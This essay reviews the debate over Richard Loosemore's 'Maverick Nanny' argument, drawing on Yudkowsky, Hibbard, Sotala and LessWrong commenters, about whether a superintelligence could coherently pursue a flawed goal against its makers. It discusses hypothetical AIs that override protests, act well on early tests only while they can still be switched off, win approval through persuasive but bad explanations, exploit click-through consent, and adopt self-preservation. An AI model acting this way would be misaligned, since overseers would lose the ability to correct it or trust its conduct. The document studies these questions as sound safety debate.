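# Replies to Richard Loosemore's Maverick Nanny Argument

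## What Loosemore argued and how the paper reached LessWrong

The Maverick Nanny is an imagined artificial intelligence whose makers tell it to make people happy, and which then forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. The name comes from Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that the idea is incoherent because a machine clever enough to carry out such a plan could not be foolish enough to adopt it. The dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn new things and act sensibly across the real world as people do, and especially superintelligence, an AGI so far beyond human ability that nobody could stop it.

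### The drip and the jars

The drip example came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a *New Yorker* article about ethical rules for machines. Marcus (2012) suggested that an all-powerful computer with the job of maximising human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip", dopamine being a brain chemical involved in reward. His next example was a self-driving car that aims to minimise harm and so never leaves the driveway. Loosemore's quotation leaves out the car, even though it shows that Marcus was complaining about easy rules in general, because following them tends to produce what we asked for and not what we want.

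Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, described a variant in an FAQ. He wrote that a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a utopia for the brains they have now.

People worried about AI used such stories mainly to teach. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, offered "intuition pumps", thought experiments meant to show that human values are complex and hard to specify. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, recalled that the stories were meant for newcomers who ask why we can't just give the machine Asimov's laws or tell it to make people happy. The dopamine drip can serve that purpose even if no machine would ever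 install one. Loosemore objected to using the same stories as predictions.

The stories assume a machine with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for states the machine is to prefer. For each plan, the machine multiplies the number for each possible result by that result's probability and adds up the products to get the plan's expected utility. It then picks the plan with the highest expected utility. If the numbers measure only pleasure, a plan with a 90 per cent chance of a universal dopamine drip worth 100 points, and otherwise worth nothing, scores 90. It beats a plan certain to produce a free and varied society worth 60 points. Consent affects the score only if someone has included it in the utility function. Pleasure is this machine's terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake, while manufacturing dopamine is a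 subgoal, which it pursues as a means to pleasure.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

Loosemore was joining an older argument. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that became MIRI, used this proposal as an example of technical failure, by which he meant code that runs as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. A network that has learned to tell smiles from frowns might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence with that network for its values might tile the galaxy with molecular smileys. Loosemore calls this machine the Smiley Tiling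 Berserker.

In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that reads expressions better than people do, and tiny smileys will not fool it. By then he had also changed his design so that the recogniser kept learning, and its reward was agreement from the humans it currently recognised.

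Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading a day later, saw no relevant difference between the two designs. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, meaning that no separate part of the machine reviews the code and rejects it when the result is silly. He argued that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so no trainer labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, the programmers' frowns come too late, because a vast number of tiny smiling faces outweighs them. He also did not think a larger network would help.

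Hibbard (2006) later argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky's AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore would take up this version of Hibbard's complaint.

I think Yudkowsky and Hibbard were partly describing different components, which is why neither persuaded the other. The AI would no doubt be superb at telling things apart in general, but Yudkowsky was worried about the component that assigns the score, which was trained earlier on examples from a world without molecular smileys. Hibbard answered that this component could itself be superb, or could keep learning. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hibbard had not exhibited an algorithm that escapes the problem, though he had not shown that such an algorithm was impossible.

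Yudkowsky returned to the exchange in a post called *Magical Categories* and took it further in a 2011 conference paper. He argued in the paper that even if the training somehow ruled out every smiley and every nanoscale doll, the AI would go on to produce as many real smiling faces as the available matter allows. He compared critics like Hibbard to people who believe in a ghost in the machine, a spirit that reads the instructions kindly. Loosemore answered that no ghost is needed, because ordinary code within the AI could check its plans against what people say they intended.

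### The argument, step by step

Loosemore thought that trading examples of this kind was unproductive, and he looked for an assumption they all shared. The fuller 2015 version of his argument is as follows.

1. **A superintelligence knows that its reasoning is fallible.** If it is as clever as its creators, it knows that its more abstract concepts fit the world loosely and that new information can overturn what it now holds true. It knows that its probabilities contain errors and that updates to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects. It also knows that it has to cut its searches short, sometimes at a point that changes the answer.
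2. **The scenario has the AI act as if its planner could not err.** The programmers explain that the drip plan is a mistake, the evidence is overwhelming, and the AI goes ahead. Loosemore calls the rule behind this behaviour the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
3. **A system that holds both is incoherent.** It knows that it makes mistakes, and its design compels it to behave as though it makes none.
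4. **Such a system would never become a threat.** Either it would have ignored inconvenient facts all through its development, and so never have become superintelligent, or it would notice the flaw and redesign itself.

Loosemore's objection to the doctrine is that once the imagined AI reaches a conclusion, nothing else it knows can count against acting on it. He does not say that the AI is certain of everything, though the doctrine is easy to misread that way. He expects any AI in the real world to attach degrees of certainty to its conclusions.

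Sotala gives the plainest account of the claim about development. He had missed the paper's point until he discussed it at length with Loosemore on Facebook. In his account, an AI is trained on increasingly difficult requests, such as putting the red block on the green block, turning off the lights and writing a sonnet. To do well, it must use a great deal of context about what the programmer means. An AI that could interpret "make people happy" as a reason to put people on the dopamine drip would be ignoring so much of that context that it would have failed long before, for example by writing a sonnet when someone asked it to move a block. Sotala accepted this as a criticism of the standard thought experiments, although he had once argued on MIRI's side.

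Loosemore also anticipates the charge that he is projecting human morals onto machines. He argues that the Nanny is inconsistent and makes no claim about whether it is wicked, so he thinks the reply that an AI need not share our values does not affect his argument.

The argument is weakest where it claims that the AI's reasoning is mistaken. In the conversation Loosemore imagines, the programmers tell the Nanny that a design error that sets it against their intentions is "a perfect example" of the errors its reasoning engine can make. This is a major claim to introduce in a line of dialogue, because the error might instead lie in the goal the programmers wrote down, and the reasoning that follows from it might be sound. Most of the dispute over logic grew from this point, and Loosemore restated the doctrine during it.

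Loosemore's evidence that anyone believes in the doctrine is also weaker than he suggests. He relies on the Golem Genie, a character in Muehlhauser and Helm's paper that has immense power and recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. They call this second trait "Literalness", and Loosemore equates it with the doctrine. But a genie can take its orders literally and still doubt its own conclusions about how to carry them out.

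### Canonical Logical AI and swarm relaxation

Loosemore argues that Omohundro, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and the popular press imagine such a rigid machine because they all assume one kind of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that goal-driven systems will, without special precautions, resist being turned off and grab resources.

In a Canonical Logical AI, the basic units of knowledge are symbols that each stand for something identifiable in the world. The system joins symbols into statements, gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives further statements by fixed rules. The symbols have no internal machinery that could make their combined behaviour unpredictable. The core is symbolic, though a neural network may be added for tasks such as processing images. A motivation system on top of this core has goals written as statements in the same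 language, breaks them into subgoals, and chooses actions by expected utility. Loosemore traces this arrangement to the early problem-solving programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

Loosemore's alternative is swarm relaxation. A single unit in such a system may not represent anything in particular, but it has active machinery inside. The units are connected by many weak constraints, any of which the others can outweigh, and they keep changing state until they satisfy as many constraints as they can. The state they settle into is the system's thought. Motivation works the same way, so there is no single line of code for "maximise happiness" and no single place where it can go wrong. The idea comes from the connectionist research of James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton in the 1980s, which modelled thinking as the joint activity of many simple connected units.

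Loosemore argues that swarm relaxation deserves more attention than Canonical Logical AI by counting working examples of each at or near human level. He finds none for Canonical Logical AI and "approximately seven billion" for swarm relaxation, meaning human beings. It is a good joke, and it does embarrass anyone who makes confident claims about how logical AGIs must behave. But he counts humans as examples of his design based on a theory of how people think, and neither class had an artificial example at that level.

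### The 2014 paper and the 2015 post

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2014 AAAI Spring Symposia, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held at Stanford from 24 to 26 March. In May 2015 Loosemore posted a longer version to LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers who shared the views he was attacking. He swapped the title and subtitle, so the new version was titled *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, with the Maverick Nanny in the subtitle.

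Loosemore made the abstract more cautious in 2015. The 2014 abstract said that a badly designed AGI would detect the contradiction in its design and "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe", while the 2015 abstract said that it would make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer". But both versions of the essay conclude that even the worst-designed logical AI "will never become" a Maverick Nanny, so the 2015 abstract is less certain than the essay's conclusion.

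Several of the additions matter for the debate that followed:

- The step about development is new. In 2014 Loosemore had the contradictory machine blow "a logical fuse" on its first day. In 2015 he asks why an AI that ignores the evidence about the drip would have done so only once, and how it could have grown up to be superintelligent if it did so habitually.
- Loosemore now appeals to engineering practice. Real developers put sanity checks into their systems all the time, he writes, and he pictures a continuum of designs running from the rigid logical kind to swarm relaxation, where sanity checks have become all of the work the system does.
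- He accuses Yudkowsky of rigging the example. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI with orders to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains instead of fixing its code. In 2014 Loosemore asked whether efficiency excuses an AI from every other constraint. By 2015 he was saying that Yudkowsky had designed the machine to fail, and that ranking efficiency low among its goals would dissolve the problem.
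- He concedes that nobody has yet built a complete swarm relaxation AGI, only components such as neural networks.

The longer version also changes how the redesign comes about. In the 2014 conclusion, the AI rewrites itself. In the 2015 version, its builders recruit it as an assistant, well before it has access to dopamine, and it recommends a move to swarm relaxation because it predicts that it will otherwise grow more unstable. This is more believable, but it fits poorly with the claim that such a machine could never become intelligent, since the AI must already reason rather well to diagnose a flaw in its own architecture. Loosemore responds that the redesign is the worst case, and he suspects that logical designs will never become capable enough to give such advice.

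The argument appeared on LessWrong before Loosemore posted it there himself. When the symposium paper was new, a commenter in one of the site's open threads introduced it with mocking quotation marks around both "paper" and "published", then objected that an agent has no reason to give up its own goals for its makers'. Users discussed the 2015 post much more fully. Including comments, the page is now about 370,000 characters long, and the essay makes up about a tenth of that. Loosemore told one well-wisher that most of the comments had been constructive and had given him at least two more papers to write. Meanwhile, his karma, a score based on other users' votes, had fallen by a net 13 points in a couple of days.

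## The dispute over logic: does an AI that overrides its makers contradict itself?

Loosemore's critics on LessWrong mostly agreed with him that the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility is absurd, but they denied that anyone believed in it. A commenter called Furcas quoted a heading from the essay, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, and answered, "No, it's not." In Furcas's account of Yudkowsky's view, the Nanny understands the protests and revises its beliefs. It learns that its programmers never wanted the drip and now regard the goal they gave it as a mistake, and it accepts that it is fallible. It goes ahead anyway because its goal is to make humans happy, and what the programmers want is not part of that goal.

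Loosemore thought Furcas had contradicted himself by saying both that the AI does not ignore the protests and that it overrides them. Furcas clarified that the AI takes in the protests, even if they have no effect on what it does.

Furcas ended with a line that LessWrong readers already knew: "The genie knows, but doesn't care." Here "doesn't care" means that a fact changes the machine's choices only if it changes the expected score. The Nanny might treat human anger as a serious practical problem, since angry people could cut the tubes, and still give the anger itself no weight.

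Telling the machine to do what we mean may not solve the problem, because programmers have to write that instruction before the machine is clever enough to interpret it. If their definition of "what we mean" is slightly off, the superintelligence that later develops from their code may understand both the definition and the error, and still pursue the definition. An instruction to adopt a better goal later has the same weakness, because the machine needs some criterion for recognising the better goal.

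A commenter under Loosemore's essay made the point by using neutral labels in place of the word "benevolence". Suppose the programmers write code that maximises benevolence as defined by a predicate called B001, and the finished AI realises that humans would have preferred B002. The commenter asked why a program that maximises B001 would switch.

This also weakens the inconsistency the essay starts from. Loosemore finds it hard to believe that an AI could be clever enough to be unstoppable and also believe that benevolence might involve forcing people to do something violently against their will. Another commenter called this equivocation. If "benevolence" means whatever the code defines, the AI may believe this and be right. If it means ordinary human benevolence, nothing in the story suggests that the AI believes this. Loosemore dismissed the comment as "both rude and incoherent" and declined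 to spend time on it. He had already told the commenter with the B001 example that he meant the word in its ordinary sense, and that the gap between that sense and the code was the subject of his essay. But a Nanny could know that the drip is not benevolent in that sense.

### Logical infallibility and value infallibility

Loosemore answered Furcas that he had invented the doctrine only as a short name for things his opponents had plainly said. To show this, he broke it into five parts:

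1. The AI decides to force people onto the dopamine drip.
2. It knows of massive evidence that the drip is inconsistent with its goal of maximising human happiness. People scream, beg it to stop and patiently explain that happiness makes sense only in the light of everything else they want.
3. Such a gross inconsistency would normally be a reason to think that the planning mechanism had failed. A properly built AI would stop and turn itself in for debugging.
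4. The AI knows its own design well enough to realise that a long chain of reasoning from a goal to a plan can go wrong in just this way.
5. It carries out the plan anyway, insisting that happiness is whatever its reasoning engine says it is.

An AI that behaves like this follows the doctrine by definition. Loosemore equates this with treating the planner as infallible, because the planner's output always overrides evidence that something has gone wrong.

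Most of the disagreement comes from the claim about evidence. The screams show that people are unhappy now, but not that the drip will fail to produce what the code measures. If the code measures total pleasure over time, a few seconds of terror before endless bliss barely reduce the total. The patient explanations are excellent evidence about what the English word "happiness" means, but they count against the plan only if the AI's goal is to satisfy the English sentence rather than the formula that the programmers wrote in its place.

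One commenter in the thread thought that "value infallibility" or "goal infallibility" would be a clearer name. The commenter imagined a Nanny whose goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a set of training examples as closely as possible. It could accept that it might be wrong about chemistry and take advice on how to proceed. But no argument about true happiness or human rights could convince it that it had misread its goal, because these are irrelevant to brain chemistry. The commenter also imagined an AI that does whatever its programmers tell it will make humans happy. It could discover that it had misunderstood them and change course, but no argument would persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead. The commenter could not see any inconsistency in either machine.

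The new name is an improvement, though "infallible" is still slightly misleading. Unlike a belief, a terminal goal is not a claim about the world that could be mistaken, so the AI can pursue its goal without thinking that the goal is correct.

Another participant objected that whether an AI has a goal it cannot revise depends on its design. The commenter who had proposed the new name replied that programs execute their code, and that if a system can change its values, it really values the process by which it changes them. The objector thought this stretched the word "goal" too far, since nobody concludes that a paperclip-making program wanted to crash just because its code made it crash. The objection is a good one, because if every program has fixed values simply by running its code, we can't infer from an AI's fixed values whether it will keep a particular aim. But the objection is compatible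 with a machine having a fixed goal, and such a machine need not contradict itself.

Loosemore also reported that at the 2014 symposium Omohundro "accepted without hesitation" that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI that he and the others were discussing. Loosemore's account is the only evidence for this. It also matters what Omohundro thought he was accepting, since even Furcas could have agreed that the Nanny behaves as the five parts describe.

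Loosemore described the AI in two ways, which made the dispute harder to settle. In the essay, the AI cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong, and treats its conclusions as "sacrosanct". In the comments, it realises that its plan is a mistake, but its wiring compels it to continue. One commenter accused him of using two versions of the doctrine, and said that "infallibility" suits the AI that thinks it is right, while something like inevitability better describes the one that knows its plan is a mistake.

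Loosemore saw no substantial difference. He said he had meant the compelled AI all along, and any vagueness came from the people who had proposed such machines. He wasn't sure what it could mean for an AI to "think" a plan correct while fully aware of the evidence against it. He also argued that a label for a behaviour can hardly be wrong. But when someone asked whether MIRI attributed the danger to AIs that believe themselves infallible, he answered, "MIRI do not think that."

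This answer weakens the charge of contradiction. An AI that believes it is infallible and also knows it is fallible contradicts itself, but nobody had proposed such an AI. The AI people had proposed is compelled to pursue a goal its makers regret, and it isn't obvious which two of its beliefs conflict.

### The gardener and the flamethrower

Loosemore tried to find the conflicting belief with an example. A superintelligent gardener has the goal of picking strawberries, and its planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener predicts that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal, and it hears the people there protesting. It has no safe mode, and it knows that its programming is lousy and that its wiring will make it go ahead regardless. Loosemore says this AI acts as though it believed its planner was always right, and he counts that as an implicit belief.

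"What's logically wrong with getting strawberries off a plant by burning them?" a commenter asked. The question is easier to answer with the gardener's goal and beliefs written out. Suppose its goal, as coded, is to separate the strawberries from the plants and deliver whatever remains to the kitchen. It believes the following:

- The flamethrower will separate the strawberries from the plants, and the gardener can deliver the remains.
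- The remains will be charcoal.
- The people in the kitchen want fresh fruit and object to the plan.
- The programmers wrote the goal badly and would now write it differently.
- The planner sometimes makes mistakes, and this could be one of those times.

All of these beliefs could be true at once, and the goal cannot contradict them because it ranks outcomes and does not describe anything. The gardener is therefore consistent, even though it is terrible at gardening.

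Adding the premise that the planner is never wrong contradicts the belief that it sometimes makes mistakes. Loosemore infers this premise from the gardener's behaviour, but people constantly act on conclusions they know might be wrong. As one commenter put it, a person can think something is the best course of action, remember that they are fallible, and still think it is best.

The same is true of a machine that maximises expected utility. In the earlier example, the drip scored 90 and the free society scored 60. Suppose the machine assigns a one in four chance that its whole case for the drip is mistaken, which would make the drip worth nothing. The drip's score falls to 67.5, still above the free society's 60. If the chance of a mistake were more than one in three, the machine would choose the free society, but only because it would expect the drip to produce less pleasure.

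A contradiction also follows from a different premise, that a plan serves the gardener's goal only if the people in the kitchen would want the result. The planner concludes that the flamethrower serves the goal, but the gardener knows that those people wouldn't want the result. The planner has then made an error, and a gardener that went ahead anyway would be as confused as Loosemore says. But this premise makes other people's wishes part of the goal, and Furcas denies that they are part of the Nanny's goal.

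The strawberry example makes Loosemore's case look stronger than it is, because burning strawberries is a bad way to pick them on almost any reading of the request. One reply pointed out that even if the goal were worded peculiarly, it is hard to see why the flamethrower would be better than picking them by hand. The dopamine drip, by contrast, is at least supposed to be very good at producing pleasure. Loosemore admitted that he had not spent much time on the strawberry example, but thought the details didn't matter as long as the AI reached its plan by some twisted rationale.

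Loosemore also insisted that the AI needs no special measure of wrongness, because everything it knows about the terms in its goal, together with the human protests, already shows that the plan is wrong. Vaniver, a commenter who argued with him at length, thought he was "sneaking in knowledge". Suppose the code maximises a function called "programmersSatisfied". Loosemore expected the AI to notice that maximising this function will not satisfy the programmers. Vaniver thought it more likely that the AI would ignore the function's name, or would take it as helpful information about what satisfies programmers.

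Another commenter, writing under the essay itself, said that the drip may result from a programming error, but that a programming error is not an inconsistency in reasoning. Loosemore answered that the inconsistency lay between two core beliefs, "My reasoning engine is infallible" and "My reasoning engine is fallible." The commenter then asked what would happen if the AI admitted that it might be wrong: "Does this mean it won't act?" The commenter added that the AI could hardly ask permission every time it moved a mechanical arm by half a degree.

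Loosemore replied that the AI's knowledge of its fallibility is always in the background, and that the immediate fact that its plan causes people concern should make it hesitate. This is a sensible thing to want from an AI, but with this reply Loosemore gives up the argument from contradiction. The AI now stops because it is designed to give weight to human concern, and an AI without that design could be just as aware of its own fallibility and carry on.

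The commenter also asked how the AI would decide whether to consult people who had not yet heard its plan. Always asking would be impractical, and acting first could be catastrophic. Choosing well between the two might be as hard as building a friendly AI. The discussion had by now turned to engineering, and Loosemore favoured letting the AI choose, trusting a very large number of weak constraints to make it choose well.

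### Would such an AI blunder everywhere?

One participant asked Loosemore what he meant by "incoherent", since humans also hold contradictory beliefs and are still intelligent enough to be dangerous. Loosemore said he had three things in mind.

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a logical AI with a contradiction at its core should be in serious trouble. Loosemore knew that there were ways to contain contradictions, but he thought they were meant for obscure parts of a system's knowledge, not for the part that controls it. He rejected the comparison with humans because his opponents kept telling him not to assume that an AI would behave like a person. That is a little awkward, because he had counted seven billion humans as working examples of his preferred design. The problem does not arise if the AI's beliefs are consistent, as the gardener's are.

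Loosemore also meant that the AI understands the flaw in its design and puts up with it, even though one might expect a superintelligence to fix something so damaging. But the Nanny would judge damage by its present goal. If it rewrote that goal to respect consent, it would expect less pleasure in the world, so it would count the repair as damage. Vaniver compared this with our attitude to evolution. We can work out what evolution selected us for, and we are happy to subvert it for our own goals.

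Loosemore's remaining complaint is much better. He argued that if the AI makes plans that conflict with everything it knows about their purpose, it should do so for other goals too, not only for human happiness. It might, for example, try to cook eggs with a table saw. He conceded that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour he was criticising, but he wasn't worried, because he expected such an AI to fail long before it became dangerous.

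This complaint is a prediction about how errors spread, and it does not depend on the AI contradicting itself. It would be right about an AI with a broken planner, but the Nanny's critics were describing a working planner with the wrong goal. A commenter who did not share MIRI's conclusions explained why these two kinds of AI might behave differently. An AI will almost certainly revise a subgoal that no longer fits reality, because the subgoal has stopped serving the terminal goal. But it has no higher goal that would give it a reason to revise the terminal goal.

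If the Nanny composts a baby by mistake, it has failed at something it was trying to do, so it has good reason to find and correct the fault. It has no such reason to correct the dopamine drip, which achieves its goal. The Nanny can have an awful terminal goal and still be excellent at chemistry, planning and predicting people. It might even do well on its makers' early tests, since doing what they mean is a useful subgoal while they can still switch it off.

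Loosemore called the distinction between terminal goals and subgoals artificial. If only terminal goals resist correction, he said, the programmers can make friendliness a subgoal. When asked what the top goal would then be, he suggested a long, "vague and generous" statement about friendliness and not going to extremes. The commenter replied that this came close to telling the AI to "do it right". Loosemore said he would rather give no goal special status and rely on a mass of contextual constraints. That design might well make a better machine, but this doesn't show that a machine with a terminal goal would be incompetent.

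Loosemore's prediction is most convincing for the kind of AI that Sotala described, which uses the same machinery to interpret every request, from moving blocks to making people happy. Vaniver accepted something close to this, saying that there may be little risk if the same software understands human values and carries out plans, but that the risk remains if different software does each job. Vaniver suggested dropping the word "superintelligent" and asking whether a "superclever" machine must also be "superwise", since everyone could agree that a superwise machine would not misinterpret its makers. Loosemore thought that cleverness and wisdom were closely tied, but Vaniver saw no sign of this in the history of software. Whether real designs separate goals from knowledge is an engineering question.

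A commenter with a background in philosophy and mathematics suspected Loosemore of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by refusing to count the exceptions. The commenter wondered whether Loosemore would say that an AI that caused a catastrophe was not a true AI. Loosemore replied that if someone claims a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, it is not a fallacy to answer that sea slugs cannot do that, because there are very good reasons to think they can't.

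The reply is fair, but we know about sea slugs' mouths by observation, whereas Loosemore's evidence that a Maverick Nanny could never be dangerous is his prediction that it would blunder everywhere. His defence therefore depends on that prediction. Another commenter, TheAncientGeek, offered a different defence, arguing that it is not a fallacy to claim that no competent researcher would build an AI that way. That is true, but the claim is about what researchers would do, and the Nanny could still be a coherent idea.

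### Orthogonality and goals that last

The principle behind the critics' reply is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence that cares only about dopamine is possible, and Loosemore is wrong to call the idea incoherent. But the thesis doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating unfriendly AI as likely, let alone certain, just because it is theoretically possible.

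A commenter in the LessWrong thread argued that even the claim that a goal and a level of intelligence can go together is ambiguous, because they might do so only for a moment, and "An AI that paperclips for only a nanosecond is no threat." The usual stories about dangerous AI require the goal to survive while the AI repeatedly rewrites itself. Before each rewrite, a less intelligent version has to predict accurately what a more complex version will do. The AI could protect its goal by refusing to learn or change, but then it would be less powerful.

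Someone replied that an AI has a good reason to preserve its goal, since changing a goal is a poor way to achieve it. The objector had already pointed out that wanting to preserve a goal is different from being able to preserve it. This is a gap in the argument for the Maverick Nanny, because nobody in the exchange showed how a self-improving AI could be sure of keeping its goal, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't cover this.

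But the gap does not help Loosemore much. Another participant warned that after many rewrites nobody could tell what an AI wanted, and that a late version might destroy everything its designers cared about. The objector agreed that AIs with flexible goals might also arrive at bad ones, such as self-preservation. An AI that loses interest in dopamine may become interested in something worse. Loosemore needs the AI's goals to change in a direction that people would welcome, and the contradiction in its beliefs was supposed to cause that change.

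## The dispute over design: would anyone build an AI like that?

An AI would not need to find a contradiction in its own beliefs if its builders had made it ask people first. Loosemore thought any competent team would do this, and that the stories themselves entitled him to assume it. They begin with engineers who do their best to make an AI friendly and fail, so he called it a bait-and-switch to answer his remedy by saying the engineers might leave it out. A commenter replied that the stories only illustrate a broader claim, that an AI can go wrong in a great many ways and nobody will think of them all beforehand. Loosemore answered that he didn't need to think of them all, because every story he had attacked relied on an AI that could not use most of what it knew when it judged its plans, and he proposed to build one that could.

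### Asking everyone first

In the essay, the checking code consults the programmers. In the comments Loosemore extended it to everybody, since the programmers were only standing in for the rest of the species. He described the procedure to jessicat, the commenter who questioned his design most closely:

1. The AI asks whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them.
2. If the plan involves force, the AI predicts how people will react and canvasses a sample of them.
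3. At any hint of an objection, it begins a serious review and asks everyone on the planet, even if there are 100 billion of them.
4. If anyone objects, it drops the plan.

People who don't understand a plan may ask questions or consult experts. If the experts don't understand it either, people can refuse because nobody understands what they would be agreeing to.

One commenter pointed out that a single spiteful person could veto everything, and expected deadlock. The veto covers only plans that force something on people. This limit helps a little, but we want some of those plans to go ahead. Vaniver asked whether a police robot should stop arresting criminals because they ask it to, or a doctor robot should skip a child's vaccination because the child dislikes needles.

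The veto also fits badly with the rest of Loosemore's design. In swarm relaxation, other constraints can outweigh any single one, but under the veto one person's "no" is enough to block an action. Loosemore does not seem to have wanted that in every case. In another comment he imagined an AI that learns that the last two birds of a species are on a nature trail, and that one has a heart condition and will die if approaching hikers frighten it. The AI considers blocking the hikers and explaining later. He expected it to decide by weighing a "fistful of considerations", which is reasonable, but then the hikers have no veto. If the AI may override them for a good enough reason, everyone else's safety depends on which reasons it considers good enough.

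A more fundamental objection came from jessicat, who agreed that the procedure would work if there were a good way to explain plans so that people approved only those that were not terrible, but said that this condition contains most of the problem. Even the first step requires the AI to have our concept of force. We would want that concept to include psychological manipulation, which an AI could carry out through text alone. The AI's concept might match ours in every example anyone checks but differ in some unusual case. The AI would then not ask anyone before carrying out a plan that we would call forcible, because it would not classify the plan that way.

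An AI that asks people for approval could still choose a bad plan. If it searches for plans that people will approve once it has explained them, it may find a good plan with an honest explanation or a bad plan with a very persuasive one, and a search that rewards only approval does not favour the first. Vaniver gave a more mundane example, in which an AI that must obtain consent puts the request in licence agreements that people click through without reading.

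Loosemore tested stories like these by asking whether the storyteller had quietly given the AI an extra goal that outranked the official one, as he thought Yudkowsky had done with efficiency. The test is useful, but the licence agreement example passes it. The AI needs no extra goal to behave this way, only a definition of consent that a click satisfies.

### Would its concepts match ours?

Loosemore used the term "alien semantics" for what jessicat was afraid of, and invented an example to describe it. Suppose we meet people whose word for "cook" covers rice, bread, meat and tea, but who also use it for carving initials on a tree and for smashing someone's head with a rock, and insist that it is all one concept. He thought alien semantics could not arise between two minds built from weak constraints.

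He reasoned that a concept in such a mind consists of its connections to many other concepts. If the AI's concept and ours overlap imperfectly, we can always form a broader concept that treats both as special cases. No single connection has much influence, so a few bad ones hardly matter, just as a few molecules hardly affect the behaviour of a gas. He concluded that there would be no "Gotcha cases", in which two concepts that seemed to match turn out to be disastrously different. Nobody would have to tell the AI that manipulation is a kind of force, because manipulation is connected with deception, deception with harm, and harm with unfriendliness. He also planned to raise the AI from a "baby state" and watch for deviations as it grew, so that nobody would have to decipher the concepts of a finished superintelligence.

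A commenter who wanted to study the mathematics asked Loosemore for a reference. Loosemore said he had not published the proof because he was still working on it, and that it would resemble those of statistical mechanics, the physics of very large collections of particles. He had already told jessicat that weak-constraint systems have no mathematical guarantees. He defended them on the grounds that they work better than anyone has a right to expect. He cited the interactive activation model, an early network that recognised words using only weak constraints and, he said, did so better than any step-by-step program.

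That is good evidence that weak constraints cope well with noise. But a smudged word is still a familiar word, and jessicat was worried about situations unlike any the AI had met. Jessicat relied on statistical learning theory, which offers guarantees only for new cases that resemble the old ones. Jessicat conceded that the theory was certainly too pessimistic, and that one could test a system by putting it through a series of changed circumstances to see whether its concepts held up. Jessicat thought this was worth trying, but also that people should prepare for the possibility that it would fail.

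By this point jessicat had reduced the argument to the assumption that errors in a concept's many weak constraints are independent. The concept goes wrong only if many of the constraints go wrong at once, which is unlikely if their errors are independent. But jessicat had little confidence in that assumption. Loosemore said that jessicat had identified exactly where they disagreed, and repeated that the constraints in such systems are extremely independent.

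An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 constraints vote on whether a plan is acceptable, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that more than half are wrong at once is less than one in a trillion trillion. But if a shared cause also makes all 100 wrong together 1 per cent of the time, the system fails about 1 per cent of the time, and adding another 10,000 constraints affected by the same cause won't help.

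Shared causes are easy to think of. For example, an AI that learns all its constraints from the same experience will have the same gaps in all of them. A plan that nobody has written about is more worrying here than the dopamine drip, which probably wouldn't slip through such a gap because nearly everything written about happiness counts against it.

Another commenter thought Loosemore was wrong even about what a failure would look like. The commenter listed terrible things a weak-constraint AI might do, such as sterilising people with genetic abnormalities or rewriting the minds of ethical minorities. Loosemore replied that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently at once. The commenter answered that none had to fail, because intelligent people have argued for every item on the list. Loosemore compared the AI to a person looking at a scene, whose thousand visual clues converge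 on one interpretation. But people agree far more about what is in a picture than about ethics, and the commenter asked what Loosemore would train the system to do. Convergence would not answer that question, because an AI could share our concepts perfectly and still have to choose between conflicting ethical views.

### Goals walled off from knowledge

So far the argument has assumed that the AI judges its plans with the same concepts it uses for everything else. The critics' Nanny, which knows what people want but does not care, has a goal that its knowledge cannot change. A commenter on Loosemore's essay used arithmetic to show how this could happen. Suppose programmers give an AI a fixed routine for addition, which has a bug, instead of letting it learn to add. The AI gets its sums wrong and never finds out, because it checks them with the same routine. A fixed routine for scoring outcomes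 would be just as hard for the AI to correct.

Loosemore's defenders replied that nobody has to build an AI with such a routine. LessWrong users discussed this in 2016 under a post by Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about the difference between learning values and learning knowledge. One commenter summed up Loosemore's position as advice not to wall off an AI's goals from the knowledge it keeps updating, and compared a walled-off design to a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button on the dashboard. Someone could build such a car, but it would take extra work for no reason.

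Another participant replied that connecting the goals to the knowledge is "not sufficient at all", because the labels in the goal system also have to acquire the meanings we want. The defender called this "more of a nitpick than a knockdown" and asked how an AI could understand "happiness" everywhere except in its own goals. That would take a kind of doublethink, and the builders would have to design the AI to allow it.

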